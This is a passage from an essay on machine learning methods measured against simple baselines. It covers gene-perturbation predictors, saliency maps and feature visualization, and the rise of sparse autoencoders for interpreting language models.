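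GEARS, a neural network that uses a graph of known relationships between genes, became the usual model for comparison. Foundation models such as scGPT, pretrained on 33 million cells, followed. These models were first compared with weak baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* tested GEARS on single genes against a baseline that assumes no change, a method that passes effects along an inferred gene network, and a deep model called CPA. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) reports that CPA was never meant for unseen perturbations, and that the linear model in the scGPT paper appears to have predicted no change for all of them.

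Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared five foundation models and two other deep models with deliberately simple baselines. One task was to predict the effect of activating two genes at once. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and the researchers tested them on the other half, with five random splits. The additive baseline predicts

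ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

where y_A and y_B are the profiles for the two genes separately and y₀ is the profile of unaltered control cells. If a gene's activity is 2.0 in control cells, 3.0 with A and 1.5 with B, the prediction for both is 2.5. The baseline never uses the training pairs. All seven deep models had substantially larger errors.

Researchers test pairs to find interactions, where the joint effect differs from the sum of the single effects. The additive baseline can't find any because it always predicts the sum. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues identified 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, and ranked each model's predictions by how far they departed from the sum. No deep model found interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change. The no-change baseline can find some because its prediction is far from the sum wherever the single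 effects are large, and in the most common interactions the two effects partly cancel or saturate.

The harder task is a gene that nobody has altered in the training data. The simplest baseline here predicts the average profile b of all the training perturbations, whichever gene is altered. A slightly richer one fits

Y ≈ GWPᵀ + b

The columns of Y are the training profiles. PCA gives each measured gene a vector of ten numbers, and these vectors are the rows of G. The rows of P are the same vectors for the altered genes, and W is a ten-by-ten matrix of fitted weights. To predict the profile for a newly altered gene, the model looks up that gene's vector and multiplies it by W and then by G. No deep model consistently beat either baseline.

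Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mostly ran the deep models with default settings, but they asked the models' developers to check the code. They also limited fine-tuning to three days and used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. Another of their results suggests that the pretraining lacked perturbation data. The linear model consistently beat everything else when they built P from perturbation experiments on a different cell line, but vectors from models pretrained on ordinary cells gave it only a small benefit over random ones.

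### The dispute over the metrics

Critics replied that the usual scores reward predicting the average. Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity by Design*, identified two mechanisms. One affects a popular score, the correlation between the predicted change from control, ŷ − y₀, and the observed change. The observed change has two parts:

y − y₀ = (b − y₀) + (y − b)

The first bracket is a shift that perturbed cells share, and the second is specific to the altered gene. Suppose the two are uncorrelated and the shared part has twice the standard deviation of the specific part across genes. Then always predicting b gives a correlation of 2/√5, or about 0.89, even though the prediction ignores which gene is altered.

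The other mechanism is dilution. A perturbation may affect a few dozen genes out of thousands. For a gene with a true effect δ, predicting no effect gives a squared error of δ², while an unbiased estimate with noise variance σ² has an expected squared error of σ². Predicting no effect therefore scores better whenever the effect is smaller than the noise. *Bias-variance analysis*, a supplement to another benchmark, also shows that a model with no perturbation effects can have a lower error than the true model.

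Mejia and colleagues showed how serious this can be by splitting the cells for each perturbation in half and using one half to predict the other. This is like repeating the experiment, so it should be close to the best possible prediction, but on one large dataset its squared error was worse than that of predicting the overall average. They proposed giving more weight to the genes that distinguish a perturbation from the others, and retrained GEARS with these weights. On pairs of genes, its median score rose from −0.07 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect and the overall average scores zero or less. On unseen genes the gain was smaller, and the retrained model beat the average only on the 5 percent of perturbations that affected the most genes. A later paper by much the same group, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, extended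 the argument to 14 datasets and 13 metrics. Deep models beat the average and linear baselines on the metrics that passed its calibration tests.

The objection weakens the result on unseen genes more than the one on pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mainly scored models by the distance between predicted and observed profiles for the 1,000 most active genes. Subtracting y₀ from both profiles leaves that distance unchanged, so the shared shift can't inflate it through the choice of reference, although dilution can still affect it. The additive baseline also makes a different prediction for every pair rather than predicting an average. Mejia and colleagues did not include the additive baseline when they evaluated the retrained GEARS, and even the larger study reports that deep models surpass it only "in some cases".

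New metrics have drawbacks too. In *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, a November 2025 talk, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze pointed out that scoring only the most affected genes leaves out the genes that a model should predict as unchanged. The choice of metric can reverse the verdict on a model. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), a model built on scGPT scored 0.962 on a test of whether its predictions match the right perturbation in simulated cells, but its error over all genes was worse than that of predicting the average.

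### Newer results on cells

The largest comparison so far suggests that the data mattered as much as the metric. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) tested more than 600 models in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*. Their company, GenBio AI, develops some of the foundation models tested. They also saw no clear benefit from foundation models on 105 single-gene perturbations from the dataset that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used for pairs. With about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines, clear differences appeared, even when measured by plain distance. Vectors from scGPT beat PCA, and vectors from databases of known protein interactions beat both. In one cell line, the best of these closed 77 percent of the gap between predicting the average and the estimated experimental error, which limits how accurate predictions can be.

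The predictor in that test used nearest neighbours, which finds the known genes with the most similar vectors and averages their effects. Diffusion models and other complex predictors that started from the same vectors did no better, although some took about 1,000 GPU-hours to train and evaluate. A network that combined all the kinds of vector did better, and reached the estimated experimental error in two of the four cell lines. For drugs, no method convincingly beat the simple controls at predicting the size of the changes.

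Other results from 2026 are mixed. *PerturbDiff* (2026) reports a diffusion model that ranked first on nearly all of 12 metrics on two large datasets and second on a smaller one. In *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026), a linear model that used text descriptions of genes scored 0.515 on correlation of changes in an unseen cell line, while the paper's proposed deep model scored 0.460. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) reports a linear method that outperforms GEARS, scGPT and State, a newer deep model, in unseen cell lines.

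In *The Delta Gap*, Gao (2026) tested GEARS on 509 unseen perturbations. Its predicted profiles had a correlation of 0.977 with the observed ones, but most genes hardly change, so a copy of the control profile would also score highly. For the changes alone, GEARS's correlation was 0.076, while predicting the average change every time scored 0.267. The shift shared across perturbations inflates this measure, which may explain part of the average's lead, but not why GEARS, which could have learned the same shift, scored so low. Retraining GEARS to match the changes raised its score to 0.179, still below the average.

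Pretraining on millions of ordinary cells has therefore only partly fulfilled its original promise of letting models predict the results of experiments nobody had run. Deep models can do better than predicting the average when they are given enough perturbation data or information about how genes interact, but a simple predictor can often do equally well with the same information.

### When a defeat lasts

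When a simple model beats a deep one, the result is more likely to keep holding for that particular deep model than for its whole class. The result against Informer still stands, but later Transformers forecast well. Similarly, Grinsztajn and colleagues' result still holds for the networks they tested, all of which learned each table from scratch.

Deep models that had lost to simple ones came back to beat them when they could learn from more information. TabPFN was trained on millions of artificial tables before it was applied to tables with a few thousand rows, PatchTST used longer histories, and the best cell models drew on databases of interactions. More elaborate networks with the same information often did no better, as the diffusion models in Cole and colleagues' test show. When a complex method loses, it helps to ask whether it had any information that the baseline lacked.

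How far the baseline is from the best possible result also matters. If repeating yesterday's exchange rate is already close to the best possible forecast, no later model will win by much. In the cell data, an estimate of the experimental error showed that the average was far from the best possible prediction, so its early wins were evidence only about the models of the time. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell from a ranking which of the two cases applies.

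## Saliency maps and synthesized images against edge detectors and ordinary photographs

An explanation of an image classifier is hard to check because nobody knows beforehand which pixels made it classify a photo as a dog. Saliency maps and synthesized images became popular ways to explain classifiers in the 2010s, while people still judged them largely by how convincing they looked. Researchers later compared both with much simpler baselines, including edge detectors, random guesses and ordinary photographs.

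### Computing a saliency map

A classifier takes an image x, which is a long list of pixel values, and computes a score S(x) for each class. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of one of these scores:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Each entry gives the rate at which the score would change if that pixel's value rose slightly. Backpropagation computes these rates, using the same backward pass through the layers as in training.

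The gradient can mislead when a score has levelled off. Suppose a score rises one for one with a pixel's value up to 1 and then stays flat. If the pixel's value is 2, the gradient is zero, although the pixel accounts for the entire score. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient along a path from a reference image x₀, usually all black, to the real image:

E(x) = (x − x₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x₀ + α(x − x₀))/∂x dα

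In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the pixel gets 2 × ½ = 1, the full score. The map's entries add up to the difference between the two images' scores.

Guided backpropagation (2014) changes the backward pass instead. Wherever the gradient passes back through a ReLU, the method sets negative values to zero, which gives cleaner-looking maps. Grad-CAM makes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across its whole input. Each filter produces a small grid of activations, and Grad-CAM adds up the grids, weighting each by its average gradient. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the one from guided backpropagation.

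### Randomized weights and an edge detector

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They took Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and replaced its weights with random values in 17 steps, starting at the output end. After each step they recomputed the maps. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave nearly the same maps even when every weight was random.

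Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several randomization steps, and the maps still scored as similar on measures that ignore the sign of each entry. But the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95 percent of them. This training gives a network no information about how images relate to their true labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the network's answer.

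They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness. The edge detector served as a control because it doesn't use a network and so cannot explain one. Its output looked strikingly similar to the guided backpropagation maps.

A network with a single convolutional layer shows how a saliency map can resemble an edge detector's output. If the network applies one 3 × 3 filter, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. The same ones are active throughout a uniform area, so the map is flat there, but the pattern changes at an edge and the map shows a line, even if the filter is random. Integrated gradients adds to the resemblance by multiplying by the input, which copies some of the picture into the map.

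### Objections to the randomization test

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied to an early version of Adebayo and colleagues' paper in *A Note about* (2018). They mainly argued that integrated gradients passes the test if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. The final version of the paper reports results with and without the signs.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed failed sanity checks on the choice of images. Most ImageNet photos show one object in the centre, so a saliency map could reasonably outline that object whether or not the network was trained. They made images that each combined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and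 both objects for an untrained one, so it passed the check.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raised two further objections. First, a method that produces only noise gets an excellent score, because two unrelated noise maps have almost no similarity, so the method appears highly sensitive to the weights. Second, randomizing from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to part of an image, such as the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave that part blank both before and after the upper layers are randomized.

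These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but they are a weaker defense of guided backpropagation on ordinary photos. Its maps stayed the same even after the last step, when no trained layers were left to explain the similarity. Yona and Greenfeld's argument does explain it, but it also implies that a viewer can't tell from a map of a typical single-object photo whether the network learned anything.

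Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation did better than the gradient and integrated gradients in another kind of test, which uses blurred patches to cover the pixels a method marks as important and measures how far the score falls. But the score can also fall because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses because images with pixels removed look unfamiliar to it. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photos with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent. When they trained new networks on photos altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.5 percent. Most of the original drop therefore came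 from the unfamiliar look of the images, and the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the photos.

They used this retraining step to test saliency methods. For each method, they removed the pixels it ranked highest from every training and test image, trained five new networks and averaged their accuracy. A good method should find the pixels that matter, so removing them should cause a large drop in accuracy. They tested 18 variants of the methods on three datasets. The table gives the ImageNet results with 90 percent of pixels removed.

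| How they ranked the pixels | Accuracy after retraining (percent) |
|---|---|
| Gradient, VarGrad version | 10.4 |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad-Squared version | 11.1 |
| At random | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 |

The three basic methods did worse than random removal here and in nearly every other condition. The exception was guided backpropagation with 10 percent of pixels removed, which did slightly better than random on all three datasets. With 90 percent removed, integrated gradients also did worse on all three datasets than the plain gradient, which it was meant to improve on.

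The two successful versions, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, compute 15 maps from noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, did no better than random removal.

The basic methods failed partly because of how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. A pixel with a large negative value may matter as much as one with a large positive value, but a signed ranking puts it last. When they squared the values first, the basic methods did slightly better than random. The test may also favour maps that mark compact areas, since a network can often fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tended to remove whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*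 (2021) reports that smoothing alone improved its new method's results on this test.

Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, but two later studies tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images. Grad-CAM was among the best methods in both the 2021 study and *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019). In the 2021 study, removing up to 70 percent of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not reduce accuracy.

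### Finding a planted trigger

Another way to know the correct answer in advance is to give the network a known fault. In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) trained networks to respond to planted triggers. For example, a small smiley-face patch made a network label any image a bullfrog. A good saliency map of such an image should highlight the patch. The researchers tested 16 methods from Captum, a popular software library, on 100 images with patches.

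The first version of the paper scored each map by its average pixel-by-pixel difference from a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Most methods beat an edge detector most of the time, but most almost always lost to a blank map. The final version used the correlation between map and mask, and tested two networks. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including the plain gradient, were modestly better than the edge detector on average, but integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were not.

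The blank map's success is weak evidence about whether the other maps are useful. The patch covered 64 × 64 of 224 × 224 pixels, or about 8.2 percent of the image, so a blank map has an average error of 0.082. Suppose another map has the value 0.5 everywhere on the patch and 0.05 everywhere else. Its average error is 0.5 × 0.082 + 0.05 × 0.918, or about 0.087. This is worse than the blank map's error, even though the map is ten times brighter on the patch and clearly shows where the trigger is. Its correlation with the mask is 1. Correlation is therefore the better score, and most of the methods still struggled to beat an edge detector on it.

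Occlusion is one of the simplest methods and dates from about the same time as guided backpropagation. It covers one part of the image, records how much the score falls, and moves on to the next part. It is well suited to compact square triggers, but Casper and colleagues warn that it has trouble with very small or large features and with sets of features that act together.

### Synthesizing an image that excites a unit

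A saliency map explains one output for one image. Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, is meant to show what a unit inside the network responds to in general. If f(x) is the unit's activation for image x, the procedure starts with random noise and repeatedly applies

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

where η is a small step size. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the method in this form. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. If the unit computed a plain weighted sum w · x, the gradient would always be w, and the image would come to look like the unit's own weights. Real units are nonlinear, so the procedure finds only a local maximum, and different starting points can lead to different images.

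The raw results tend to look like noise, so researchers add constraints, such as requiring that the image still excite the unit after small shifts and rotations. These constraints produce the striking pictures that made the method popular, but they also make it unclear how much of a picture comes from the unit rather than the constraints.

The obvious alternative to synthesizing an image is to run the network on many photographs and keep those that activate the unit most. Supporters of synthesized images argued that photographs can mislead. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not show which of the two a unit responds to, whereas a synthesized image should contain only what activates the unit.

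### Human tests against photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared synthesized images with photographs in tests on people. Participants saw reference images that strongly or weakly excited a unit of the InceptionV1 network, then chose which of two new photographs excited it more. In the first experiment, with 10 participants, they were right 82 percent of the time with synthesized references, 92 percent with photographs, and close to the 50 percent expected by chance without references. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were on average 3.7 seconds faster.

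A second experiment with 23 participants gave the same ranking. In the version closest to the first experiment, synthesized images scored 72 percent and photographs 91 percent. Photographs still scored higher when participants saw only one reference image. Experts did no better than laypeople, and results were much the same for units selected as especially easy to interpret as for random ones.

Photographic references had an advantage because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how networks behave on natural images. They tested only one feature visualization method, the popular 2017 version by Olah and colleagues, and always asked about the images that activated a unit most and least.

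Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested the argument about dogs' eyes more directly. They showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a different square covered, and asked which copy excited the unit more, which someone who knows what causes the unit's response should be able to tell. They recruited 323 people online and analysed the answers of 50 in each of five groups. Accuracy was 67 percent with synthesized images, 66 to 67 percent with photographs and other kinds of reference, and 60 percent with no references. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63 percent.

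Synthesized images helped, but no more than photographs, on the task that was supposed to show their advantage. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness probably does not explain the participants' low scores.

Synthesized images are more useful when nobody has the right photographs. Casper and colleagues asked 1,000 people to identify planted triggers from images produced by nine synthesis methods, none of which used images containing the trigger. Participants chose from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5 percent accuracy. One version of feature visualization, applied to the output unit for the target class, was among the best methods, while another version was among the worst. No single method helped people identify the triggers more than 50 percent of the time.

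### Adoption and use today

Saliency maps were in wide use before anyone ran these controls. Gradient maps for modern image networks date from 2013 and guided backpropagation from 2014. By 2018, Adebayo and colleagues were describing some of the methods as "widely deployed", and another team had built guided backpropagation into a system for finding shadows in ultrasound images. The first randomization results appeared that year in a workshop paper, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues' *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), and Hooker and colleagues' benchmark followed within months. The methods stayed in circulation despite the failures. The Captum library, which its developers described in 2020, offers both guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM.

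Guided backpropagation became a standard tool for debugging image classifiers too early. So did integrated gradients, though the evidence is less one-sided because its signed maps do respond to the classifier's weights. Both methods did worse than the plain gradient in the ImageNet retraining test and the final trigger test. Grad-CAM has a better record.

Researchers still use saliency maps routinely, and some now check them with controls. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) teaches the randomization test as a minimum requirement. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) used Grad-CAM to check that its classifier relied on the signer's hand, then randomized the classifier's top layers and confirmed that the maps became almost uniform. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) uses saliency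 maps to score generated images. The scores agreed well with human judgments when computed with SmoothGrad, but not with Grad-CAM and similar methods, so a method that does well on one task does not necessarily do well on others.

*Feature salience* (2026) argues that many saliency-map methods highlight whatever stands out visually. Brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out, so a map can mark them correctly without showing that the network used them. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for maps of networks that detect AI-generated pictures. It also cites a comparison on ordinary object recognition in which several methods beat a random baseline.

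Feature visualization went longer without a test. Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009, and after the 2017 version appeared, researchers used it to study InceptionV1 extensively. Borowski and colleagues described it as "widely used" in 2020, the year they ran the first comparison using human participants for units inside a network. It also became standard prematurely as a way to predict how units respond to natural images.

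Later work has often left photographs out of the comparison. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), 191 participants saw images from the 2017 method, images from one of two versions of a new method, or no references. In one of its tasks, *VITAL* (2025) asked 58 people how well synthesized images matched photographs that excited the same unit. This task treats photographs as the standard and doesn't show what a synthesized image adds for someone who already has them. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that people understood single units no better in larger models or in models trained on more data.

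Activation maximization is also used in neuroscience, where the aim is to produce new images rather than to explain a network. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle (2025) used a network-based model of the brain to optimize images for exciting chosen regions of the human visual cortex. Shinkle then showed the images to people in an MRI scanner to test whether those regions responded.

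## How sparse autoencoders became the standard tool

Saliency maps and synthesized images came into wide use before anyone had tested them against simple alternatives. Researchers working on language models did compare sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with other methods early on, but mostly on how easily a person or another model could describe their latents. Tests on practical tasks came later, after SAEs had become the default tool for most of the field.

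### Sparse word vectors

Researchers applied SAEs to language well before the current models. Word vectors such as GloVe and word2vec represent each word by a few hundred numbers, and a reader can learn very little from a high value on one of them. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) trained an SAE that turned vectors of 300 numbers into sparse vectors of 1,000. To test whether the new numbers meant anything, they took the four words with the highest values on one of them, added a fifth word with a low value, and asked people to find the added word. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. People succeeded 23 percent of the time with the original GloVe vectors, 28 percent with an older sparse-coding method and 68 percent with SPINE.

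Some of that gap may come from tuning. Subramanian and colleagues searched for SPINE settings that grouped related words together, but ran the older method with its inventors' recommended settings, which suited a different goal. They also tested both methods' vectors on seven language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, once with GloVe and once with word2vec. Although SPINE's vectors were much easier to interpret, the older method's did better in eight of the 14 comparisons.

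### From artificial data to a one-layer model

Interest in SAEs grew after Elhage and colleagues published work on superposition in 2022. That December, the AI safety company Conjecture posted early results in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The researchers made artificial activations by adding up a few known directions at a time, drawn from a set with twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained SAEs on these activations. For each true direction, they found the most similar learned one, then averaged the similarities. To their surprise, the SAEs recovered the true directions almost completely, as long as the sparsity penalty stayed within a nearly tenfold range.

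Nobody knows the true directions in a real network, so the team looked for indirect signs that had accompanied success on the artificial data, such as the point at which some latents stop activating. These signs looked different in a small six-layer language model, and the team could not tell whether the SAEs had found the model's concepts. They did not try any other method on that model. They also warned that using SAEs on the largest models might cost more than training the models. Lee Sharkey, one of the researchers, later called the language-model results "underwhelming" and regretted including a tentative estimate that the small model held over 100,000 features, because many people read too much into it.

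Two papers in autumn 2023 gave much stronger evidence. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied two small models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They had a language model describe each latent from text that activated it, then predict the latent's activations on other text from the description alone. Each latent's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. The first five latents in one SAE scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. On average, latents scored higher than neurons, random directions, PCA and ICA, though the advantage faded in later layers. Cunningham and colleagues did not compare SAEs with linear probes.

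A month later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. They studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active. The neuron most correlated with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

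One of the researchers rated a sample of 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. On a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model kept 79 percent of the layer's benefit to its predictions. However, the interpretability tests compared latents only with neurons, which were a weak baseline because the project started from the observation that neurons respond to unrelated things.

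In a January 2024 update on their Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers reported that they had found interpretable latents in an eight-layer model but had no clear evidence that these were the model's "true features".

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

Whether SAEs would scale to large models was still an open question. On May 21, 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for which they trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic had released that March. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance. In the largest SAE, 65 percent of the latents never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did.

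Many latents responded to abstract ideas across several languages, and some also responded to images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues found latents for security flaws in code, deception and flattery. They warned against reading too much into these, since a model can represent lying without lying. Their large-scale interpretability test again used neurons as the comparison.

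The latent that became famous responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic increased its activation in a copy of the model and let the public talk to the result. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the altered model would recommend spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The programmer Willison (2024) blogged that the model seemed to be gone after about 24 hours.

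The demonstration showed that the latent strongly affected the model's output, but not that an SAE was the best way to get that effect, since Anthropic could also have told the model to keep mentioning the bridge. The latent's name was also open to question. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, an early response, praised the work but pointed out that when the latent was active, the text usually had nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had found that the strongest activations were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included references to other bridges and tourist attractions.

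### Gemma Scope and its cost

Few researchers outside large companies could afford to train SAEs on this scale. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), a ready-made set of SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. The main release had more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, and there were more than 2,000 SAEs counting versions with different levels of sparsity.

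They used a newer design that fixes a flaw in the standard penalty. Suppose a latent's strength should be 2. With λ = 1, a penalty on the size of the strength z gives the loss

(2 − z)² + z

Suppose a latent's correct strength is 2, and the SAE's training loss at strength z is (2 − z)² + z, where the second term is a penalty that grows with strength. This loss is lowest at z = 1.5, so the SAE underestimates the strength. The loss for Gemma Scope's SAEs instead adds a fixed penalty for each active latent, regardless of its strength. With a penalty of 1, the loss is 1 at z = 2 and 4 at z = 0, so it is lowest at the correct value. Each latent also has a learned threshold, below which its strength is set to zero.

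Training the set took over 20 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3, and the team stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, or more than 20 million gigabytes. Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, has estimated what it would cost to repeat the training. GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. If one chip performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, then

0.2 × 3.14 × 10²³ / 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 175,000 hours

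At $1.20 to $2.00 per chip-hour, this comes to between $210,000 and $350,000. The estimate excludes the cost of running Gemma to produce the activations and the cost of storing them. Potts adds that the estimate may be too low because he assumed faster, lower-precision arithmetic than DeepMind seems to have used.

This is a large sum for a university group, but it comes to less than $200 per SAE in the release, and anyone can now download the SAEs for free. Potts makes a more telling comparison with linear probes and other small supervised models, arguing that researchers could train thousands or even millions of them for the price of one large SAE.

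Lieberum and colleagues mainly measured how well their SAEs reconstructed activations and how much worse the model's predictions became when it ran on the reconstructions. For interpretability, they repeated earlier results in which people rated three kinds of SAE about equally. These tests included only SAEs. Their list of open problems included using SAEs to improve performance on real tasks, such as steering and detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), "compared to fair baselines".

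### The case for adopting SAEs

The main argument for sparse autoencoders was that superposition requires more directions than ordinary PCA or ICA can return. Templeton and colleagues argued that if concepts are directions and are in superposition, some form of sparse dictionary is the natural thing to try.

There was also less competition than it might seem. One alternative was to build language models without superposition, so that each neuron would stand for one concept. Bricken and colleagues tried this and concluded that it could not work. They illustrated the problem with a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron turns on only for the first context, the model predicts that token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss is

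¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron turns on for the first two contexts, the model always has to choose between two tokens, and its loss is

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition.

Bricken and colleagues also tried several older algorithms for finding sparse dictionaries. They preferred SAEs partly because SAEs could handle billions of activations, and partly because they worried that the older algorithms were too powerful and might extract concepts that the network itself could not access. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as one of the network's own layers, which makes this less likely.

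SAEs also appealed to researchers because, unlike probes, they might find concepts that nobody had thought to look for. The examples were impressive too, since no earlier tool had produced millions of candidate concepts from a commercial language model, many of them easy to recognize and some with visible effects on its output.

Enthusiasm also spread through personal contact. agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, attributes much of it to Neel Nanda, a leader of the Gemma Scope project who was mentoring many young researchers. By January 2025 even a critical paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), was calling SAEs "a popular tool".

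### Potts's objection

On August 5, 2024, while SAEs were becoming the standard tool, Potts wrote on Twitter that the convergence on them seemed premature because there was "no record of empirical successes" to justify neglecting other methods. In a 2026 essay, he wrote that SAEs had dominated interpretability from roughly May 23, 2024 to March 26, 2025. He recalled junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach, and compared them to people who say "carpentry" when they mean hammers.

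Potts accepts that strong theory can justify a large investment before there is evidence, but he thinks the theory behind SAEs was too weak for that. One problem is that the solution is not unique. If an activation contains a concept at strength 2, the SAE can represent it with one latent at strength 2 or with two identical latents at strength 1 each. Both give the same reconstruction and the same standard penalty, and therefore the same loss. The number of latents is also fixed in advance, so if a concept is missing from an SAE, the network may not represent it or the SAE may have left it out. Potts would have preferred the field to spread its effort over several methods.

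He has a stake in the question, since he helped create a benchmark on which SAEs did badly at steering and works on a rival family of methods. His claim that there were no successes is also too strong if it covers describing latents, because Cunningham and colleagues had compared SAEs with PCA and ICA on that in 2023. For practical tasks, though, DeepMind's own list of open problems supports him. Researchers had widely adopted SAEs by August 2024, but DeepMind's researchers were still hoping that others would make fair comparisons on detecting jailbreaks or steering a model.

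Potts also complains that negative results from outsiders had little effect until prominent supporters of SAEs changed their minds. agarriga likewise says the turning point came when DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving from SAEs to linear probes.

### The position in 2026

Anthropic had shifted its attention by March 2025, though to close relatives of the SAE. A transcoder reads the input of one part of a network and reconstructs that part's output, so it imitates a computation instead of rewriting a single activation. A crosscoder reads several layers together:

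z = f(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + b)

Here x₁ and x₂ are activations from different layers, each with its own encoder matrix, and f keeps z sparse. Some crosscoders can also compare two models and show which concepts they share. Potts sees all of these methods as continuations of the same idea, because each uses a sparse approximation of a network to explain it.

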